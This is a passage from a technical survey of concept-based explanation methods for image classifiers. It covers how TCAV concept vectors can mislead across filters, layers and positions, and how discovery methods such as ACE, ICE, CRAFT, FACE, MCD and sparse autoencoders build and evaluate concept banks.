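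Suppose that brightness contributes a variance of 0.5 to each activation, and that each also has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The direction that separates the groups most cleanly is then

$$w \propto \left(1,\; -\frac{0.5}{\sigma^2 + 0.5}\right)$$

This is a special case of a formula that Pahde and colleagues derive for noise at any angle. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the filter is (1, −0.83), about 40 degrees away from the pattern. The average gap between striped and plain images is still 1, but the variance within each group falls from 0.6 to 0.18, so the filter is clearly the better stripe detector.

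The filter can be badly wrong when used as a CAV. Suppose the logit depends only on the second activation, with gradient (0, 1). Stripes don't affect that activation, so they don't affect the logit. But the filter, scaled to length 1, is (0.77, −0.64), which gives every image a sensitivity of −0.64 and the class a TCAV score of 0. The user would wrongly conclude that stripes count against the class. Retraining against new random images wouldn't reveal the mistake, because brightness tilts every new CAV the same way, so the effect would look very consistent in the significance test.

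The scale of the activations also affects the learned direction. If one activation is multiplied by 1,000, an unpenalised logistic regression gives it a weight 1,000 times smaller, even though the concept's effect on that activation is 1,000 times larger. Rescaling the activations before training reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people usually skip it.

One remedy is to replace the linear classifier that finds the direction with a simpler calculation, subtracting the average activation for the other images from the average for the concept images. Brightness is unrelated to stripes, so it averages out given enough images. A feature that accompanies the concept doesn't average out, so this method would still pick up the pinstripes in the "CEO" pictures.

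Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of CAV on images where they controlled the concept, such as skin photographs with an inserted timestamp. They took the "true" direction to be the change in a picture's activations when they added the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16, the pattern was closer to this direction, but the filter detected the concept better. The pattern's closeness is not very surprising, because it is a difference between average activations, which should resemble the average change almost by construction.

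In a more independent test, Pahde and colleagues used the CAVs to change the network, which they had trained to rely on the timestamp. They retrained it with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV. The timestamp received 62% of the relevance in a heatmap before the correction, 55% after correction with a standard filter CAV, and 26% after correction with a pattern CAV. In two other architectures, the pattern CAV's advantage was at most a few percentage points.

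Wenkmann and Garreau, however, found that the different ways of computing a CAV gave very similar vectors. The two findings may be compatible, because the tilt depends on how the noise is distributed across the activations, and a strong penalty on large weights brings a classifier's CAV closer to the difference of averages. Both CAVs are quick to compute, and a TCAV score that changes sign between them shouldn't be trusted.

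### Layers that disagree

The user also has to pick a layer. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) treat CAVs for one concept in two layers as equivalent if a step along the first produces exactly a step along the second. They prove that this requires the computation between the layers to be linear, apart from a component that repeats with every step along the first CAV.

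A ReLU shows why real networks don't meet this condition. Suppose a step along the CAV raises a ReLU's input by 0.1. The output rises by 0.1 if the input was 1, but stays at 0 if the input was −1. The same step in the earlier layer therefore has different effects on different images, so no single vector in the later layer can match its effect on every image.

In a ResNet-50, the CAVs for "striped" detected stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer that Nicolson and colleagues tested. One late layer suggested that stripes raise the logits for "tiger" and "leopard", while earlier layers suggested no sensitivity. To measure how common such disagreements are, they calculated the share $q$ of layers in which a concept's TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs, and defined the agreement as

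$$|2q - 1|$$

The agreement score is 1 if all layers point the same way and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.868 across 16 concepts and six classes in the ResNet-50. The layers split evenly in only 2.1% of cases, but 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers pointed the opposite way from the rest.

Nicolson and colleagues suggest that each layer represents a different component of the concept, and they recommend testing several layers. When the layers give conflicting results, the user can report a sensitivity for each layer but has no good basis for a claim about the whole network.

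### Concepts that share a direction

Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called Elements, with images of small coloured and textured shapes, to control which properties occur together. In one version, colours and shapes were independent. In a second, triangles were the only red shapes, and in a third, red and triangle always occurred together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as a concept is to itself.

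For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" should matter. When colours and shapes were independent, TCAV gave that result. When only triangles were red, "red" also got a high score. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did not use colour. They attribute the high score for "red" to the overlap between the CAVs.

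That inference could be wrong. When every red shape in the dataset is a triangle, redness is good evidence for a triangle, and a network could give it some weight without making a mistake on those images. One could check with red striped squares, which that version of the dataset lacks. If they raised the "striped triangle" logit more than blue striped squares did, the high score for "red" would be correct.

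CAVs for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosine similarities. A shape in Elements has only one colour, so the CAV for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green". A table of cosine similarities between all the CAVs in a study reveals such links with little computation, but it doesn't show whether they come from the example images or from the network. If two concepts always occurred together in training, the network may have no separate directions for them.

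### Where the concept appears

A CAV can also depend on position, because TCAV flattens the feature maps. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the classifier can put its weight on the left half of the grid, and the CAV then represents "stripes on the left".

To make this visible, Nicolson and colleagues put the weights back into their grid. Let $w_{ij,m}$ be the CAV's weight for feature map $m$ at cell $(i, j)$. The length of the part of the CAV at that cell is

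$$N_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_m w_{ij,m}^2}$$

A cell where $N_{ij}$ is near zero contributes almost nothing to the sensitivity, whatever the image shows there. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples in which stripes could appear anywhere, the map of $N_{ij}$ was roughly even, at least when averaged over many CAVs. When they confined the concept to one side of the examples, the values were larger on that side.

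They also trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left" and tested it with separate CAVs for stripes on each side. The left-hand CAV scored high, while the right-hand one often couldn't be distinguished from random CAVs. So position-specific CAVs can test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears, provided the user knows they are position-specific.

### Altered examples

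The faults described so far are accidental, but someone can also produce a misleading score on purpose. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, did this by making small changes to the concept images, without changing the network or the photographs being explained. The altered images made the important concept "scaly" look unimportant for several classes of snakes, and made corgis look important for recognising honeycombs. The effect varied with the class, concept and layer. Images altered to mislead TCAV on one network also misled it on some others, so keeping the network secret offers limited protection.

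Brown and Kvinge describe the concept images as a single point of failure, since one small set can affect the explanation of every later input. This weakness is most serious when the person who supplies the images has an interest in the result, as a company might when auditing its own model. An auditor should collect at least one concept set independently and keep the exact files so others can repeat the analysis.

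### Checking a CAV before using its score

Nicolson and colleagues tried their checks on a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. They used 70 images for each of 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular blood vessels, and for three features that might skew the network's predictions: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

The clinical CAVs trained against random images were only 50–65% accurate, when guessing would give about 50%. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept instead raised this to 60–75%. The scores were therefore weak evidence that the network judges skin much as a dermatologist does, even though irregular features scored high for the malignant class and many of the clinical concepts had similar scores across layers.

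Another problem was that the CAV for regular blood vessels had a higher cosine similarity to the CAV for irregular blood vessels than to any other, although the two concepts have opposite medical meanings. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the shared contrast images and conclude that none of the clinical scores can be interpreted. Both CAVs probably represented mostly visible blood vessels, much as CAVs for brown and black hair both represent hair. The obvious next step would be to train a relative CAV on irregular against regular vessels.

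The CAVs for the distracting features were 80–90% accurate, so their scores deserved more attention. The map for dark borders had most of its weight at the top of the image, and randomly flipping the examples improved accuracy but hardly changed the map. For rulers, one layer indicated a positive influence on the malignant class and another a negative one. The two CAVs' accuracies differed by less than a percentage point, so the test couldn't settle whether the network relied on rulers.

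The order of these checks is sensible because accuracy and cosines take very little compute and can rule out a CAV before anyone interprets its score. A careful user would add a second set of concept images from a different source and compare the scores as well as the vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the number of random images needed for a stable CAV varies with the network, the layer and the training settings, so a number that worked in one study may be too small in the next. Their advice to split the random images among several runs applies to TCAV scores. Someone who wants to remove a concept from a network needs one stable vector and should train it on as many images as possible.

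## Building a concept bank without labels

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of and collected pictures for. Discovery methods instead build the concept bank from recurring patterns in a network's activations, usually for images of one class, and people name the patterns afterwards.

### One table as the product of two

Suppose someone cuts photographs of chain saws into 10,000 pieces and runs each piece through ResNet-50. The activations after the averaging step form a table $A$ with 10,000 rows, one per piece, and 2,048 columns. A discovery method approximates this table as the product of two much smaller ones:

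$$A \approx UW$$

$W$ is the concept bank, with one direction in each of its $K$ rows, and $U$ holds $K$ coefficients for every piece. With $K = 25$, the two tables together have about 300,000 entries, compared with 20 million in $A$. The approximation can be good only if many pieces share the same few patterns.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the main discovery methods all minimise the same quantity, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $A$ and those of the product:

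$$\min_{U,\,W} \|A - UW\|_F^2$$

This is a long-studied problem called dictionary learning. Methods for solving it differ in the constraints they place on $U$ and $W$. K-means clustering puts a single 1 in each row of $U$ and zeros elsewhere, so each piece belongs to exactly one concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions in $W$ to be perpendicular and have length 1. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in $U$ or $W$. A sparse autoencoder computes $U$ from $A$ with a small neural network and lets only a few coefficients in each row be nonzero.

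A layer with three activations is enough to see what these constraints do. Let (2, 0, 1) be the direction for a saw blade and (0, 1, 1) the direction for an engine. A crop that shows both might have the activations

$$(2, 1, 2) = 1 \times (2, 0, 1) + 1 \times (0, 1, 1)$$

NMF can describe this crop exactly, with a coefficient of 1 for each concept. If k-means had the same two directions as its cluster centres, it would assign the crop to only one of them. The squared distance from the crop is 2 to the blade and 5 to the engine, so k-means would assign it to the blade and the description would omit the engine.

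PCA can't return both the blade and engine directions, because its directions must be perpendicular and these two aren't, since both raise the third activation. If it kept the blade, its second direction would be proportional to (−2, 5, 4), which has a negative value that a layer ending in a ReLU could never produce. The two directions would still rebuild the crop exactly, but the second would mean something like "engine, minus part of what a blade looks like".

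Fel and colleagues compared the three older methods on the last layer of ResNet-50, using ten ImageNet classes:

| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Share of zero coefficients | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | one concept per row | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| PCA | perpendicular directions | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | no negative entries | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

The error is relative to the size of the activations. Instability was measured by learning several banks from different subsets of the images, pairing up their directions, and calculating how far apart the two directions in each pair pointed. NMF was nearly as accurate as PCA and much more stable. PCA can also miss a concept that hardly varies, such as the dog's head in a set of dog photographs, because it picks the directions along which the activations vary most.

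The common formula covers the factorization but doesn't specify what a row of $A$ should describe, and ACE, ICE and CRAFT each define the rows differently.

### ACE: clustering image segments

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). In ACE, each row corresponds to an image segment. They applied it to 100 ImageNet classes and the Inception-V3 network, with 50 training images per class. An algorithm groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour to divide each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments tend to contain whole objects and the small ones textures.

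ACE then resizes each segment to the network's input size, fills the area around it with grey, and records its activations in a late layer. It groups the activations into 25 clusters with k-means and keeps the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre. It drops clusters that have very few members or come from only one or a few images. If the class is police vans, this step would remove a patch of grass from a single photograph but keep asphalt, which is in almost all the photographs. Finally, ACE treats each remaining cluster as a set of concept images and computes its TCAV score.

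Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the clusters make sense to people by showing 30 participants six images at a time and asking which one didn't belong. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. But they often disagreed about what to call the concepts. When asked to describe each one in a single word, an average of 56% gave the most common word or a synonym.

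In Ghorbani and colleagues' ranking, the players' jerseys were the most important concept for "basketball", ahead of the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they examined. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. This supports the idea that the segments contain evidence the network uses. The ranking is less secure because it is based on TCAV's count of positive derivatives. The ball ranks first under Schrouff and colleagues' scores, which also account for magnitude.

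ACE sometimes finds what looks like the same concept several times. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network distinguishes them. Some clusters were also incoherent, but none of these ranked among the five most important for any of the 100 classes.

The grey filling is a more basic weakness. Fel and colleagues argue in the CRAFT paper that it can bias the concepts, because a cut-out on a grey background is an unusual input. Two segments might be clustered together partly because they have similar outlines. They also object that the cleaning steps discard an unknown amount of information, and that a segment containing two concepts gets only one label.

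### ICE, and whether grass is one concept or two

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, a method that works without segments. ICE takes the feature maps of the last convolutional stage, makes each cell a row of $A$, and then applies NMF. ResNet-50's maps have 49 cells, so 100 photographs give 4,900 rows. The network processes only whole photographs, so there is no grey filling.

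In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues criticise ICE on the grounds that it finds localised concepts, so that grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top count as different concepts. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) also write in *FACE* that ICE only discovers localised concepts.

In ICE as published, Zhang and colleagues instead stack the cells from all images and positions into one table and learn a single bank from it. The rows don't record position, so if grass produces the same activations at the top and bottom of an image, both rows get the same coefficients. Zhang and colleagues justify the stacking by pointing out that a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere in the image. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) also describes ICE as a single bank with one coefficient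 for each concept and position.

So in ICE only the coefficients have positions, not the concepts. The criticism would be fair for a CAV trained on flattened feature maps, as in TCAV, because such a CAV has separate weights for every cell. It could also be partly true of ICE in practice, because a cell's activations depend on its surroundings. Grass below a treeline may produce different activations from grass at the lower edge of a photograph, and the factorization might then separate the two. That separation would come from the difference in activations, not from how ICE is built.

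Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in reconstructing the activations from the factorization. They multiplied $U$ by $W$, passed the result through the head, and checked whether the network still made the same prediction. They did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means was clearly the worst. The gap between PCA and NMF grew with the number of concepts. They still recommend NMF because people found its concepts easier to interpret.

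### CRAFT, step by step

CRAFT also uses NMF, but each row of $A$ describes a crop of an image. The crop is usually larger than one cell's patch and, unlike ACE's segments, has no filling around it.

CRAFT first selects the images that the network assigns to the class, whatever their labels. A set for "shovel" includes photographs that the network misclassifies as shovels and leaves out shovels that it assigns to other classes. Fel and colleagues select images this way because they want to explain what the network classifies as a shovel, and using only correctly classified images would hide some of the network's biases.

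Next, CRAFT cuts random rectangular crops from these images and enlarges them to the input size. Modern training methods often use cropped images, so a crop resembles the training data more closely than a segment on a grey background does. The network processes each crop, and CRAFT averages each feature map into one number. In ResNet-50, this gives 2,048 non-negative activations per crop.

NMF then finds $U$ and $W$. Finding the best pair is computationally intractable in general, but finding one table is easy when the other is fixed. The algorithm therefore solves for $U$ with $W$ fixed, then for $W$ with $U$ fixed, and repeats until the error stops falling. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts per class in all their experiments.

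To interpret a concept, a person looks at the crops with the largest coefficients for it. For "chain saw", Fel and colleagues identified two parts of the saw (the engine and the blade) and four parts of the scene (a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk). CRAFT then ranks the concepts with total Sobol indices, which measure how much the output varies when the coefficients change. It marks each concept's location with a concept attribution map.

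A new image needs no new factorization. CRAFT keeps the bank and looks for the non-negative coefficients that best rebuild the image's activations $a$, a problem called non-negative least squares:

$$u = \arg\min_{u \ge 0} \|a - uW\|^2$$

Solving for all the coefficients together matters when concepts overlap. Suppose a photograph shows only the blade from the earlier example, so $a = (2, 0, 1)$. The dot product of $a$ with the engine's direction is 1, which suggests that an engine is present. Non-negative least squares gives 1 for the blade and 0 for the engine, because the blade already accounts for the third activation.

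Banning negative coefficients changes the result for $a = (3, 0, 1)$. Ordinary least squares would give 1.44 for the blade and −0.22 for the engine, but a negative amount of engine is hard to interpret. Non-negative least squares gives 1.4 and 0, and leaves a small part of the activations unexplained.

CRAFT learned the bank from crops, so the coefficients of a whole photograph are harder to interpret. A blade that fills a crop raises the averaged activations much more than one that occupies a tenth of a photograph. A small coefficient can therefore mean that the concept is faint or that it covers only a small part of the photograph.

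### Splitting a concept in an earlier layer

Some patterns that NMF finds have no obvious name. Fel and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network's later layers bring images of the same class closer together so that a linear layer can separate the classes. This may blend concepts that were distinct in earlier layers.

When a concept is unclear, CRAFT repeats the factorization at an earlier layer. It selects the 10% of crops with the largest coefficients for that concept, takes their activations from the earlier layer, and runs NMF on this smaller table. The new directions are sub-concepts of the first one, and the user can repeat the step to build a hierarchy. This makes the choice of layer less critical than in TCAV, although the user still has to decide where to begin and which concepts to split.

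Fel and colleagues tested recursion with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. In the first test, participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that came from a different concept. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder among crops of a concept | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder among crops of a sub-concept | 74.8% | 67.0% |
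| p-value of the difference | 0.18 | 0.043 |
| Preferred the sub-concept as the better match | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Both groups did far better than chance, so the concepts were already fairly coherent before any splitting. The gain from recursion is small, and among the experts it could easily be due to chance. These scores are well below the 99% for ACE, but the tests differ. ACE had already discarded the segments far from each cluster's centre, and CRAFT has no such step.

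The last row comes from a second test. Participants saw one crop and two groups of crops, the concept and the sub-concept it belonged to, and chose the group that suited the crop better. About three quarters chose the sub-concept. This clear preference is unsurprising, since a narrower group that contains the crop will usually resemble it more. A fairer test would have compared the sub-concept with an equally small group that a simpler method had split off from the same concept. Neither test examined whether the network uses the sub-concepts.

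### Many banks for one table

NMF often has several solutions that fit equally well. In the blade and engine example, suppose that every crop contains some of each, and that the two most extreme crops are

$$(4, 1, 3) = 2 \times \text{blade} + 1 \times \text{engine}, \qquad (2, 2, 3) = 1 \times \text{blade} + 2 \times \text{engine}$$

A bank with these two mixtures as its concepts also rebuilds every crop without error or negative numbers, so the table gives no reason to prefer the pure blade and the pure engine. The ambiguity would disappear if some crops showed only a blade and others only an engine, so small random crops help here too. But parts that nearly always appear side by side may stay mixed.

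Fel and colleagues acknowledge that CRAFT's solutions may not be unique, but they are reassured by the low variance between runs in their experiments. However, those experiments measured how the class score changed as they removed or restored concepts, and two different banks could produce similar curves. The instability of 0.14 in the earlier comparison is better evidence because it measures how much the directions themselves differ. It suggests that NMF's banks are fairly reproducible for ImageNet classes with plenty of images. Fel and colleagues warn that a class with few images may give a poor bank.

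The user must also choose the number of concepts, $K$. With PCA, going from 25 to 26 concepts leaves the first 25 unchanged and adds one. As Zhang and colleagues note, NMF refits all the concepts together, so any of the old ones may shift or split. A user who reports that a network has a concept for "calm ocean" should check that it still appears when $K$ changes. Bhusal and colleagues varied $K$ from 5 to 50 in their NMF-based method. On ImageNet and COCO, another photograph collection, their measures of faithfulness rose sharply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off. This supports 25 as a default for those measures, but it doesn't show that the network has 25 concepts for a class.

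A larger $K$ also gives people more to read, and Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants rarely wanted more than 32 concepts. Even 25 concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes 25,000 directions, in a layer with 2,048 activations. Most of these directions must therefore overlap with others, either because classes share concepts or because the network stores more concepts than the layer has activations, known as superposition.

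NMF also needs activations without negative entries. A ReLU guarantees this, but many newer networks, including most vision transformers, also produce negative activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) therefore used two variants in their comparisons in *Archetypal SAE*. Semi-NMF allows negative entries in $W$ but not in $U$. Convex-NMF builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations. Both keep the coefficients non-negative, but one concept can now lower an activation that another raises, so concepts are no longer strictly parts that add up.

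### Making the bank preserve predictions

ACE, ICE and CRAFT all find concepts without using the head. The reconstruction error weights every activation equally, though some may affect the logit more than others. If two activations are each off by 0.2, and their weights in the head are 0.1 and 10, the first error changes the logit by 0.02 and the second by 2.

Bhusal and colleagues found that this matters in practice. They took photographs that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", the network then got only 40% of them right. Their method, FACE, adds a second term to the NMF objective:

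$$\min_{U \ge 0,\, W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\|A - UW\|_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the network's probabilities for the real and rebuilt activations, respectively. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two are equal and grows as they differ more. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of matching predictions relative to matching activations. ConceptSHAP also uses the network's predictions to search for concepts, but with a different objective.

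In the same test, FACE's reconstructions kept every prediction correct for all the classes. The average divergence also fell, by an amount that varied widely. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet it went from 0.240 with CRAFT to 0.220, and for a smaller network, MobileNetV2, from 0.400 to 0.221. Bhusal and colleagues use a standard inequality to turn the divergence into a guarantee:

$$\sum_c |p_c - q_c| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

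At 0.220 the right-hand side is 0.66, so the guarantee is loose and still allows a third of the probability to move to other classes.

CRAFT minimises only the reconstruction error, so if its algorithm finds the best solution, no other bank of the same size should have a lower error. Yet FACE had the lower error on all three datasets with MobileNetV2 and on one of three with ResNet-34. FACE starts from a more careful initial guess and uses a different algorithm, so part of its advantage may come from better optimisation rather than the new term. Running FACE with $\lambda = 0$ and the same starting point would separate the two effects. Bhusal and colleagues did vary $\lambda$ over a very wide range, and found that a small penalty improved faithfulness while a large one harmed it on ImageNet and COCO. The best value differed enormously between datasets, so users can't simply copy it from one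 to another.

The two methods sometimes rank different concepts first. For "rabbit", CRAFT ranks the head first and FACE the fur on the body. For a network that recognises grey hair, CRAFT's main concept is the hair, while FACE's is facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. This goes further than the evidence, because the new term checks the predictions of the bank as a whole. Many banks can preserve the same predictions while dividing the activations differently, just as the mixtures of blade and engine rebuilt the same crops. One could test the claim with photographs of young faces with grey hair and old faces with dark hair. FACE hasn't had a user study, so nobody knows whether the extra term makes the concepts harder to understand.

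### Concepts with more than one direction

The methods so far represent each concept as a single direction. A wheel seen from the side and a wheel seen from the front may change the activations in two different ways, and NMF would then list them as two concepts or blend them. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) lets a concept be a subspace, which can be a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

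Like ICE, MCD starts from the activations in the cells of the feature maps. It tries to group cells whose activations lie in the same plane through zero, a property that k-means doesn't use. A few points from such a plane are enough to rebuild any other point in it, so MCD writes each cell's activations as a combination of as few other cells' activations as possible and groups cells that appear in one another's combinations. Two cells can belong to the same concept even if their activations are far apart. PCA then finds perpendicular directions within each group, and a rule of thumb sets how many to keep.

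Once the subspaces are known, MCD splits any activations into one part per concept, plus a remainder perpendicular to all of them:

$$a = a^{(1)} + a^{(2)} + \dots + a^{(K)} + a^{\perp}$$

The length of $a^{(k)}$ gives the strength of concept $k$. If the head is linear, multiplying each part by the class weights $v_c$ gives contributions that add up exactly to the logit minus the constant $b_c$. Sundararajan and colleagues called this property completeness for Integrated Gradients, where the contributions come from pixels instead of concepts.

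However, the sum includes the remainder, which may be large or impossible to interpret. The split also has to be unique, and Vielhaben and colleagues' assumption that any two subspaces meet only at zero doesn't guarantee this. Three different lines through the origin of a plane meet only at zero, but you can write a point in that plane as a sum of points on the three lines in many ways. Uniqueness requires that no direction in one subspace can be built from directions in the others.

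Vielhaben and colleagues report that MCD needs significantly fewer concepts than one-dimensional methods to account for the same share of a prediction. The comparison somewhat favors MCD, since ten planes contain as many directions as 20 lines. Using fewer concepts is still useful if each plane corresponds to something a person would call one concept. Kůr and colleagues fit MCD into the same framework as NMF by letting a concept's coefficient be a list of numbers instead of a single number.

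### Sparse autoencoders and their instability

NMF works on one table at a time and slows down as the table grows. A sparse autoencoder can learn one bank for a whole dataset, because it trains on small batches like other neural networks. Its first layer, the encoder, turns activations into coefficients, and the second layer multiplies those coefficients by the bank to rebuild the activations. In the TopK version, the encoder keeps only the few largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

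Fel and colleagues trained such autoencoders on several vision networks, including DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without class labels. For DINOv2, they made 50 passes over more than 250 million patches from ImageNet. They then retrained, changing only the random seed, paired each direction in one bank with a direction in the other, and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. The table shows their results for DINOv2 with banks of 2,000 concepts. RA-SAE is their own method.

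| Method | Variance of the activations explained | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The TopK autoencoder rebuilt the activations far better than either form of NMF, but its concepts changed from run to run. In one example, the closest match in another run for the second most important "rabbit" concept had a cosine similarity of only 0.58. An average similarity of about 0.5 could mean that roughly half of the concepts return and the rest are new, as Fel and colleagues interpret it, or that every direction has turned by 57 degrees. In either case, a user who names a concept from one run may not find it in the next.

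The proposed solution, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, ties the bank to the data. An ordinary autoencoder can put a direction anywhere, even where no image ever produces activations. The archetypal version requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of patches would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first summarise the patches as 32,000 cluster centres $C$. RA-SAE, the relaxed version, also allows a small deviation $\Lambda$:

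$$W = MC + \Lambda$$

The entries of $M$ are non-negative and each row sums to 1. This constraint raised the similarity between runs to 0.927 with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of the improvement may come from the initialization, because the published code starts each direction at one of the cluster centres. Two runs that share the centres would also share their starting point, whereas ordinary autoencoders start from random directions.

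A method that always returned the same arbitrary bank would score 1 for stability, so stability alone doesn't show that the concepts are correct. Fel and colleagues therefore also built collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether each object got its own concept. On DINOv2, the relaxed version identified the objects with 94% accuracy, against 81% for the TopK autoencoder and 83% for Semi-NMF. This is stronger evidence than the similarity between runs, but the test was easier than working with real photographs because the bank had exactly as many concepts as there were objects. For real photographs, the right number of concepts is unknown.

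On ordinary photographs, RA-SAE found 16,000 concepts in DINOv2, including one that responds to shadows cast by dogs and another that responds to barbers but not to their customers. Few people would have thought to test for these with TCAV. But DINOv2 has no class scores, so this bank describes what the network represents, not how it reaches a decision. For classifiers, Fel and colleagues measured how closely a bank's directions match the class weights $v_c$ in the head. In a ResNet-50, the average cosine between a class's weights and the nearest direction was at most 0.33 for the TopK autoencoder and about 0.6 for the archetypal versions. A high value means the bank contains directions the head responds to. A cosine of 1 wouldn't be ideal, though, because a direction identical to the weights for "zebra" would just restate the class, without separating the stripes from the horse.

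## Whether a concept bank is complete

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still be far from enough to explain a network's decisions. To test whether a set of concepts is enough, they propose discarding everything about an image except its concept coefficients and measuring how accurate the network remains. The same paper introduced ConceptSHAP, which divides the result among the concepts.

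### Accuracy from the concepts alone

The calculation starts with the activations for each part of an image, such as the 49 cells of ResNet-50's last stage. Yeh and colleagues scale the activations $a_t$ of part $t$ to length 1 and take their dot product with each concept's direction. They set products below a threshold $\beta$ to zero, because a small product means only that the part doesn't resemble the concept, and then scale the vector of remaining products to length 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, a part with products of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets the coefficients 0.89, 0.45 and 0. A part with products of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 gets the same coefficients, although it resembles the first two concepts less, so the second scaling loses some information.

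A map $\psi$ then turns the coefficients of all the parts back into activations, and the network's own head $h$ classifies the result. Yeh and colleagues use a small neural network with 500 hidden units as the map. If $y$ is the correct label and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

$$\eta(W) = \frac{\max_\psi P\big[\arg\max_c h_c(\psi(u)) = y\big] - r}{P\big[\arg\max_c f_c(x) = y\big] - r}$$

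Suppose a network distinguishes 50 equally common animals, so random guessing is right 2% of the time. If the network is right for 90% of the photographs, and for 80% when it has only the concept coefficients, the completeness score is (0.80 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.78 / 0.88, or about 0.89. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means no accuracy was lost.

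The completeness score can be computed for a concept bank from any source. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) suggest computing it for concepts labelled for TCAV and labelling more if it is low. The score doesn't show which concept is missing, and removing a single concept can lower it from 1 to 0, as in a case constructed for the 2019 paper.

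### Learning the bank and the map together

Yeh and colleagues also search for a bank with a high score. They leave the network unchanged and train the directions and the map at the same time, so that the head gives the correct label a high probability $p_y$. Two further terms are meant to make the concepts easier to interpret:

$$\max_{W,\,\psi}\ \log p_y(\psi(u)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{KN} \sum_{k} \sum_{t \in T_k} a_t \cdot w_k - \frac{\lambda_2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \cdot w_k$$

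The objective is averaged over the training images. $T_k$ contains the $N$ image patches most similar to concept $k$, where $N$ is half the average number of images per class. The second term therefore rewards directions that have many patches close by. Ideally, these patches will all show the same thing. The last term penalises concepts that point in similar directions.

Larger values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ favour coherent, distinct concepts over accuracy. Yeh and colleagues advise choosing large values that still keep the completeness score high, usually above 0.95. Vielhaben and colleagues object to any such preference, because it can make a network look more interpretable than it is. If a network relies on a pattern that nobody could name, a method that favours coherent patches will tend to miss it. The completeness score should then drop, unless the map can make up for the missing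 pattern.

### Coloured shapes and animal photographs

Yeh and colleagues first tested their method on images where they knew which concepts mattered. Each image contained a random selection from 15 shapes, in random colours and positions. A network learned to predict 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended on only five of the shapes. Some labels depended on whether one shape was present, and others on a combination of shapes.

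Each discovery method had to return five concepts. For each concept, participants saw the ten nearest patches and chose the shape the patches had in common from the list of 15. The 20 participants were graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning, and eight of them judged each method. The table also gives an automatic score for how accurately the directions detect the five relevant shapes.

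| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Answers matching the most common one (of 5) | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| k-means | 3.8 | 4.8 | 0.86 |
| ACE, with patches | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| ACE, with segments | 2.8 | 4.8 | n/a |

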